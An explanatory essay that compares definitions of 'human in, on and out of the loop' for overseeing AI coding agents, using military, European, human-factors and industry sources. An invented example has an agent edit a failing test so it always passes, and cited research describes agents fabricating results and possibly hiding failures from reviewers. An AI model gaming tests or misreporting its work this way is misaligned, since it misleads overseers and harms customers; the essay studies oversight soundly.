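The US Air Force predicted in 2009 that people would move "on the loop", and assumed that they would monitor a machine live and be able to override it. A developer who watches a coding agent has much the same job. She reads the commands and edits as they appear, interrupts the run when it goes wrong, and types a correction before the agent continues.

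Watching agents saves less attention than it seems to. If each agent makes a decision every 80 seconds and she needs ten seconds to understand each one, she can follow eight agents at most, and 30,000 agents would need about as many people to watch them as to approve their decisions. The agents finish sooner because they no longer wait for her approval, but she can save attention only by letting some decisions pass without looking at them.

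A person watching an agent may also see an action too late to stop it. If the agent sends a command that deletes a database in half a second, the interrupt key can only prevent the next command. The crew of the missile-defence ship had ten seconds to intervene because the software announced its plan and waited, which an agent that runs freely does not do.

Another developer might leave the run alone and review only the finished result. Suppose the agent works for three hours on a copy of the code, and the company's software won't release the agent's changes until she accepts them. By the weapons definition she is in the loop for the release, because no change reaches customers unless she acts. She is out of the loop during the three hours. The safety of that arrangement depends on what else the agent can do. If it can also send email, it could write to a customer during the run, and she couldn't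 recall the message by rejecting the code.

In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Kief Morris (2026) of the software consultancy Thoughtworks uses the phrase in yet another sense. He divides programming into a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and learn from it, and a "how loop", which produces the code, tests and other materials along the way. The how loop contains smaller loops, the innermost of which writes and tests individual pieces of code. People often use "in the loop" to mean a gatekeeper in that innermost loop, but Morris objects that agents write code faster than the gatekeeper can inspect it.

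He recommends working on the "harness" instead, meaning the specifications, quality checks and guidance that govern the agent. Suppose the agent writes code that copies customers' email addresses into a log file. A developer in the loop deletes the line or tells the agent to delete it. A developer on the loop, in Morris's sense, adds a test that rejects any code that logs an email address, then lets the agent try again. If the agent would otherwise have made this mistake in 2% of 500 weekly runs, the test saves her ten corrections a week.

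Morris's engineer doesn't need to watch a run or be able to stop one. This is closer to the European guidelines' meaning of "on the loop", in which a person intervenes in the design and monitors how the system performs, than to the Air Force's. Morris writes "Let's call this 'on the loop'", as if the term were new, and mentions neither the military nor the European use. Thoughtworks calls similar work "supervisory engineering" and places it in a "middle loop" between writing code and releasing it. The term "supervisory engineering" resembles Ferrell and Sheridan's "supervisory control", but the wording alone doesn't prove that anyone borrowed it.

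| What the person does | Can she stop an action as it happens? | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors a weapon live, with an override (2009) | Yes, if the link works and she has time | The weapon carries on |
| Watches an agent and can interrupt it | Yes, if she notices in time | The agent carries on |
| Reviews the finished result | No, though she can refuse the result | The agent finishes, and its changes wait for her |
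| Improves the harness | No | The agent carries on under the old tests and instructions |

A sensible company would probably combine all of these, because a test that rejects logged email addresses catches that mistake at any hour, when a person watching might miss it, but the person can notice mistakes that nobody has written a test for.

### Out of the loop, or outside one of them

Morris puts "vibe coding" under the heading "Humans outside the loop". The user describes the program she wants, tries what the agent produces and asks for changes, without caring how the code works. In Morris's terms, she is outside the "how loop" but still runs the "why loop". Nobody can try out an autonomous weapon's attack and then revise it in this way.

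Morris sees a serious drawback to her position. He accepts that users care about what software does, not about tidy code for its own sake. But agents, too, work faster and get stuck less often on well-structured code, so neglecting the code eventually makes every change slower and more expensive.

Morris's own proposal might also end with people outside the how loop. In his "agentic flywheel", agents study test results, running costs and users' behaviour, then recommend improvements to the harness. At first people decide on each recommendation. Later the agents score their recommendations for risk, cost and benefit, and the software automatically applies those with suitable scores. Morris suspects that for routine work this will come to look much like humans out of the loop, although he expects the harness to make the resulting systems sturdier than vibe-coded ones.

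Anthropic measures its progress towards that point on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works "without a human in the loop". At AL5 a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution and put it into use. One level lower, AI "leads" the work, which means it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In August, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at this level, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

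The word "supervises" in that definition covers both a researcher who reads every experiment as it runs and one who glances at a summary at the end of the week. The second researcher could have full authority over the agent but little idea what it did, and so be "out of the loop" in the human-factors sense.

### What users do as they gain experience

The best data on how people supervise agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a tool meant to protect users' privacy to analyse millions of interactions in Claude Code and through Anthropic's developer API. It covers the period before Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code.

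New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people who had used it only around ten times. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

These two trends are consistent. A newcomer who has to approve each command can refuse the bad ones, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run without asking, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving individual actions to monitoring and stepping in when needed, which is very close to the move from "in" to "on" the loop.

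That reading is reasonable, but the numbers don't show that experienced users supervise well. People who liked the tool were more likely to keep using it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. They may also have set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. A count of interruptions also leaves out the harmful actions that nobody interrupted, so a user who stops the agent five times over variable names but misses a command that exposes a password still has a high interruption rate.

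Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This is far below METR's 16 hours, but METR's figure is the time a task would take a skilled person. Anthropic timed the agent, which may do the same task much faster and which users can interrupt. Even allowing for this difference, Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

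It also opposes rules that require a human to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. It suggests that regulators ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose such rules, since they would slow its product. But Roff and Moyes, who campaign for tighter rules on weapons, also hold that pressing a button isn't control. The harder part is turning "in a position to intervene effectively" into something an inspector could check.

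### What engineers expect

In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, banking and government for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). Nearly all agreed that keeping a human in the loop was the current default, and many expected to move to "on the loop". The study defines both terms much as weapons policy does.

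An engineering consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies said that humans should always be in the loop at the start, and that as confidence in the system grows, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human." He also described a case in which engineers moved too fast, giving one vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch, which could work without anyone watching.

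The speed of feedback also matters. A developer of airline crew-planning software found AI most valuable when crews have to recover from a disruption, because the results come back in seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where they take weeks. A person on the loop of a monthly plan would learn of a mistake long after the agent made it.

Two of the people interviewed couldn't move to "on the loop" even if the technology were ready. One works for a bank whose policy requires a human in the loop for every AI system. The other builds surveillance systems for defence, and his country's law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions. Bosch and colleagues say that law rules out "on the loop". He thought it would change quickly in a war. His country is stricter than the United States, whose Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that a human only supervises.

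A telecoms architect wanted one AI system to write the code and a separate one to write the guardrails, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work. If the same agent writes both, it may misunderstand the task in the same way twice, and the code then passes a test that checks for the wrong thing. The same problem applies to Morris's flywheel. An engineer who lets agents improve their own harness would need some independent check on the changes, or the tests could slowly come to match whatever the agents already do.

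These interviews are good evidence of what experienced engineers plan and fear, but weaker evidence of what will happen. Bosch and colleagues chose interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional contacts, and don't claim that the sample is representative. Their main hypothesis, which they leave for later studies to test, is that an organisation gets into trouble when it gives AI more authority than its testing, data, containment and human oversight can support, and wastes effort when it builds more safeguards than the AI's authority requires. If it is right, whether moving from "in" to "on" the loop is progress or decline depends on what else has changed.

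### Levels named after the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level of their scale after what the user does and do not use the loop terms. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's abilities, so a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom. The last column of the table below compares their levels with the loop terms.

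| Level | The user's role | How they divide the work | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps when she asks | In the loop, as in the 1950s: she does much of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and work together, and hand tasks back and forth | In the loop, in the same sense |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her knowledge and preferences | In the loop whenever it asks |
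| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is risky | In the loop for those actions, on or out of it for the rest |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and she can watch it and use an emergency stop | On the loop if she is watching, otherwise out of it |

The term "observer" describes a person's job more clearly than "on the loop" does. The scale also separates the collaborator, who does part of the work, from the approver, who may do none of it. Both count as "in the loop", but the experiments on operators who lose track of a system suggest that the collaborator would find it easier to take over.

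Feng and colleagues place the approver near the top of their scale, whereas Sheridan and Verplank put approval in the middle of their ten levels. The placements differ because Sheridan and Verplank's list describes a single action and Feng and colleagues' describes a whole job. If an agent takes 300 actions during a job and asks for approval of three, the user has full control over only 1% of them.

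None of the names fits Morris's engineer, because the scale describes the person who uses an agent during a task, and she works mostly between tasks. She doesn't operate the agent or approve its actions, and she may not observe it, but she may influence its behaviour more than an observer does.

### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues complain that formal accounts of the user's changing role, such as these scales, leave out how much mental effort each change demands. An approver has to know the subject, remember the agent's plan, follow what it has already done and foresee what the next action might cause. She usually has her own work to do as well.

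Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces reasoning, plans, commands and results faster than its user can read them. Most of its requests for approval are routine, so she begins to approve them from habit. She also loses practice at the work the machine has taken over, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, so she becomes worse at recognising a bad action.

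Their warning about training on careless approvals applies to style as well as mistakes, because a model could learn to produce the confident summaries and oversimplified plans that tired people accept. They also cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task fabricated files or gave unsupported results instead of reporting the failure. An agent that could predict which parts of its work a user never opens might leave its failures in those parts.

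The evidence is uneven. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite bears directly on oversight. It found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model is much less relevant, because those people weren't supervising an agent. A more direct test would follow the same overseers for months and count the mistakes they miss.

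The strongest objection seems to be that people adapt. They learned when to trust search engines and may learn the same about agents. Anthropic's data give this some support, since experienced users interrupted agents more often. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. Their answer shows why adapting would be difficult, but not that people can't do it. The usage data don't settle the question either, because they don't show whether people who change how they supervise catch more mistakes.

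"Oversight degrades the overseer" also conflates fatigue with loss of skill. Overseeing causes fatigue, which a break can relieve. People lose skill because they hand over the work, and they would lose it even if they never reviewed anything. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A programmer who spent the other 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code by hand might tire of reviewing but keep the knowledge she needs to do it. The slogan is therefore too strong as a general law, though it may well describe a company that gives people nothing to do except approve agents' work.

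Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and shifts to address fatigue, and regular work without AI to maintain skill. They also suggest that users write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, and that they let the agent finish a sensible unit of work so that they can review related changes together.

The risk to skill may be greater for beginners, who lack the knowledge that experienced engineers can use to adapt. A specialist in financial software told Bosch and colleagues that AI tools make senior engineers much more productive but juniors less effective, because juniors don't understand the system well enough to check what the tools produce. If companies then hire fewer juniors, in ten years they will have fewer people who can supervise an agent.

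Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring oversight directly by planting known mistakes, or "canaries", in an agent's output. A company could then estimate the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches, which is missing from Singapore's advice on choosing a loop position. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted mistakes, her true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. To estimate it within five percentage points, the company would have to plant nearly 300. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, and the software would have to stop each one from taking effect if she approved it. She might also regard the test as surveillance, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. That risk grows if her employer uses the results to judge her performance.

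## One coding agent described in each vocabulary

A developer who reviews an agent's work can be in the loop, on it or out of it, depending on whose definition applies. In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to make the website refuse expired discount codes. The agent makes 200 tool calls in an hour of working time, one every 18 seconds on average. Her rules allow 190 of them in advance, including all file reads, file edits and test runs. The agent needs her approval before making the other ten, such as installing a library or running a script on the test database, and she does other work between these requests. When the agent has finished, she reviews the final change, and the shop's software won't release it until she accepts it.

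At call 140 the agent can't get one of the tests to pass, so it edits the test. The test used to check that a code stops working at midnight on its last day. Now it passes no matter what the website does, and codes keep working for an extra day. The agent doesn't ask about this edit because call 140 is one of the 190. The edit is three of the 400 lines in the final change.

### The label under each definition

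In weapons policy, Human Rights Watch considers a person in the loop if the machine can select targets and deliver force only on her command. Applying this definition to a discount code is only an analogy, and the shop first has to decide which of the agent's functions is critical. If it is release, the developer is in the loop, because nothing reaches customers until she accepts it. But if the agent sent the customer list to an outside website during the run, refusing the release wouldn't bring the list back.

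The 190 calls look more like the automatic defences that Human Rights Watch describes in the same report. The report quotes the writer Peter Singer on a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Singer thinks the human's part in the gun's decisions is mainly the initial programming, since the operator has half a second to veto. The developer's part in the 190 calls is likewise mostly the rules she wrote beforehand, and she isn't even watching. By this analogy, she is out of the loop for those calls.

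Under the guidelines the European Commission published in 2019, a person in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. If one tool call is one cycle, the developer steps in during 10 of 200 cycles, or 5%. The definition requires only the ability to intervene, and she has an interrupt key, but she is busy elsewhere and many calls finish in under a second. She fits the European definition of "on the loop" better, if setting the rules and checking the result count as designing and monitoring.

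The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), restates "in the loop" more strictly, as people directly validating or correcting every AI decision. By that wording she isn't in the loop, unless her final review counts as validating all 200 decisions at once. She may be "in command", though, because her rules for the 190 calls are much like the limits in the portal's example, where a company lets an AI system handle customer emails but decides which questions it may answer.

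In supervisory control terms, she is a supervisor. She sets the goal and judges the result, while the agent closes the fast loop of editing, testing and editing again. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class both monitoring and supervisory control as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. So even within human factors, the same person can be called both a supervisor and out of the loop.

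Nobody can tell from the design whether she is out of the loop in Endsley and Kiris's sense. A researcher would have to stop her at call 150 and ask which files the agent has changed, what the library was for, and what will happen to a code that expires tonight. She can click "approve" without knowing any of this, so she may be out of the loop even while the software is waiting for her. Like the participants in their experiment who had worked under full automation, she might know basic facts, such as that the agent edited some tests, but not realise that one of them no longer checks anything. Those participants were choosing routes, so the size of the effect on a programmer could be quite different.

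Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) combine the two ideas in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*. After meetings between researchers and industry, they defined in, on and out of the loop by whether the driver has physical control and how closely she monitors the situation. Under these definitions, a developer who lets an agent write the code would be on the loop while she follows the run and out of it when she turns to her email, so her label could change several times an hour without any change to the software.

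### The same hour with the loop redrawn

Each definition so far has included its own assumption about the size of the loop. The next table applies the same definitions to loops of different sizes.

| Definition | One tool call | The whole task | The release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons policy, by analogy | In for 10 calls, out for 190 | In, because the agent can't finish without her approvals | In |
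| European guidelines | In for 10 calls, at most on for 190 | In, if one task is one cycle | In |
| Supervisory control | The agent closes this loop, and she approves 10 calls | Supervisor | Supervisor, judging the result |
| Endsley and Kiris | Out, unless she follows the call | Depends on how well she has kept track | Depends on how well she understands the change |
| What happens if she does nothing | 10 calls wait and 190 run | The agent halts at the first call that needs approval | Nothing goes out |

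As with Chapa's drone swarm, the label depends on where one draws the loop. A company that wants to advertise a "human in the loop" will draw it around the release, while a critic will draw it around the tool call, and both will describe the same hour correctly. Under the weapons definition, no human was in the loop when the agent edited the test at call 140, but one was when the edit went out to customers.

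The label from supervisory control hardly changes, because that vocabulary already describes a fast loop inside a slow one, with the person in the slow one. The label from Endsley and Kiris can also change, but for a different reason. The person may follow the run badly and still understand the finished code change well, or the reverse.

### Whether anything comes back

Wilson and colleagues conclude that "loops of any kind" are a poor metaphor for decision systems, because a loop has to return to its starting point. A program that decides loan applications has no return path. It might draw on payslips, bank records and a credit score, but its decision goes to the applicant, and the employer who issued the payslips never hears of it.

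Their premise doesn't hold for the coding agent, because its test results go back to the model that made the edits. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes AI-based automation in general as such a loop. Sensors record the environment, a model infers a result from the data, and the result becomes a command that changes the environment. This description fits a factory robot or a coding agent, but not the loan program, because refusing a loan doesn't change the payslips.

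However, the results go to the model rather than the developer. Suppose call 120 is the script on the test database. Her approval lets the script run, but the output goes to the agent, and she won't find out what the script did unless she opens the log. She controls the call but isn't told its result. Wilson and colleagues draw this distinction between a control loop, which leads by default to some altered action, and an information loop, which only keeps people aware of events.

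A person can be in either loop without being in the other. A colleague who gets a message about all 200 calls is in the information loop and might notice call 140, but he has no button to press, while the developer, who does, may know less than he does. People could call either of them a "human in the loop."

The release is closer to the loan program. Once the change is live, customers use old codes for an extra day, and the loss may turn up in the accounts a month later. If nobody tells the developer or gives the figures to an agent, the decision to release has no return path. So Wilson and colleagues are right about the release but not about the tool calls.

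Their practical advice, to find out what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it, applies either way. They cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, in which humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped on creation tasks but hurt on decision tasks, and also hurt where the AI alone was better than the humans alone. Writing code is a creation task and approving a call is a decision, so the review gives more reason to worry about the ten approvals than about using an agent at all.

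A pairing that does "worse than the better of the two" can still do better than the developer alone. Suppose she would catch 60% of faulty requests on her own, an automatic checker would catch 80%, and the two together catch 75%. She does better with the checker than without it, but the shop would catch more by relying on the checker alone.

The EU's data protection supervisor similarly warns that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't serve to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame while a possibly faulty system stays in use. If the extra day of discounts costs the shop £20,000, the record will contain the developer's acceptance of the change but nobody's approval of call 140.

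### Human in the loop or AI in the loop

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems described as having a human in the loop actually have an AI in the loop. In their example of a human in the loop, people correct a program that recommends videos, and the program takes in the corrections but still decides what to show. In their example of an AI in the loop, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, a program warns that the patient has diabetes, and the physician decides whether to change the prescription. The AI is in the loop here because the treatment would go on without it.

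The idea had appeared under other names. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes "machine-in-the-loop" decision-making, in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision.

Natarajan and colleagues expect the two arrangements to be nested. A well-defined part of a job is usually a human-in-the-loop problem, while the larger job is an AI-in-the-loop one. One of their examples is software engineering, where people must actively make decisions about the whole but a program can take over a part such as detecting vulnerabilities. In the invented case, a human is in the loop while the agent chooses each tool call and the developer occasionally corrects it. An AI is in the loop at the release, because the developer makes the decision and the agent has only assisted.

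This nearly reverses the language of weapons policy. By analogy with Human Rights Watch's usage, the developer is "in the loop" at the release because she decides, whereas Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human in the loop" for cases where the AI decides. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) instead defines the term by who does most of the work. A human is in the loop when AI does most of it and a person validates it. The agent wrote all 400 lines, so by this test the release has a human in the loop again.

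Even the examples that Natarajan and colleagues list leave some doubt about how to classify the release. They class fraud detection, in which AI flags transactions and humans confirm them, as automation with a human in the loop. A developer who accepts any change that passes its tests is confirming in much the same way. Their point about the physician gives a better test, which is what the person could still do without the AI. This developer could still do her job by writing the code by hand, but a vibe coder who can't program couldn't build the website.

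The distinction is most useful for deciding what to measure. If the agent is in charge and people correct it, the shop might count how many of its actions were right. The agent scores 99.5% if 199 of the 200 calls were fine. If the agent is there to help the developer, the shop should measure whether the work achieved its purpose, which it hasn't, because codes still don't expire on time. Natarajan and colleagues consider this second kind of evaluation essential when an AI is in the loop.

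But the distinction doesn't cover what happens when the developer is away, and it is hard to apply to an agent that shares the decisions with her. Cheng and Cheng think the boundary moves as agents learn to carry out actions themselves, and describe a hybrid in which the agent takes the routine decisions and people take the risky or exceptional ones. The invented run is such a hybrid, but its rules treated call 140 as routine when it was exceptional.

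### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the terms by a person's causal role in a process instead of her position. Her role is constitutive, or "in the loop", if the process can't produce an output without her. It is corrective, or "on the loop", if the process produces an output by default but she can prevent or change it. The paper compares a constitutive human to a gate and a corrective one to a switch. A person whose signature is required has a constitutive role even if she signs carelessly.

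The ten calls and the release are gates, so the developer is in the loop for them. Her part in the other 190 is corrective, and Baum and Laux divide such roles by when the person acts:

- Synchronous: she watches the run and presses the interrupt key.
- Asynchronous: she reads the log on Friday and changes the rules for next week.
- Anticipatory: she sets the limits before the run starts.

Their own example is a self-driving car. The car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, which is a gate. It picks a route that she can override, which is a switch. It brakes in an emergency too fast for her to react, but she may be able to adjust how sensitive the braking is beforehand, which is anticipatory control. Most of the 190 calls resemble the emergency braking.

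The term "anticipatory control" describes call 140 better than the language of weapons policy, which by analogy puts the developer out of the loop. She wasn't watching, but her own rule gave the agent permission to edit tests. Baum and Laux count this kind of limit as anticipatory control only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limit afterwards, and a limit that nobody can revise is just part of the design.

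Baum and Laux also distinguish a person's role in a process from her role in one result. If the developer interrupts at call 80 and redirects the agent, she becomes a necessary cause of that run's result, although most runs would have finished without her.

The definitions are hard to apply to the task as a whole. The developer is in the loop only if every run needs her, and on the loop only if every run can finish without her. On Monday the agent requests a library and halts until she approves it. On Tuesday it needs no approval and runs to the end. If the process is everything between her request and the finished code, she is neither in the loop nor on it. Baum and Laux would divide the task into smaller processes, as they do with the car. That works, but it produces a list of gates and permissions instead of a label, which may be the better answer.

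They are also not entirely clear about batch reviews. They treat a review that must happen before the decisions take effect as a delayed form of synchronous, on-the-loop control. By their definition, the review should be a gate if the decisions wait for the reviewer, and a switch only if the decisions would go out on schedule without her.

Their scheme also classifies arrangements by how independently the person thinks. In a "complementary" arrangement, she could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means. In a "hybrid" one she couldn't, as when a surgeon can see tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display. Suppose the developer reads only the agent's summary, which reports that all tests pass. The arrangement still counts as complementary because she could have read the 400 lines, even though everything she knows came from the agent. The label therefore doesn't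 show whether she will find the three altered lines, which depends on what she actually reads.

Baum and Laux claim that human oversight is always corrective. They define an overseer as someone prepared to monitor a process and able to intervene in it to reduce risk substantially, so someone who merely rubber-stamps every request doesn't qualify. The warning about rubber-stamping is sound, but the general claim fits awkwardly with the EU AI Act. Article 14, on human oversight, also requires two people to confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it, which makes their confirmation a gate. Baum and Laux could reply that these two people act as both gate and overseer, which their scheme allows.

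They regard such double roles as a problem for designers because a person who helps run a process may lack the distance to judge it. The developer chose the task and may want it finished by five o'clock. Where a separate overseer for each decision isn't feasible, they suggest putting one at another level to look for patterns. A colleague reviewing a month of runs might find that in 4% of them agents had edited failing tests. The finding would come too late for this release, but he could add a rule requiring approval for such edits. An agent that tried the edit from call 140 would then have to ask the developer, who might still approve it without reading it.
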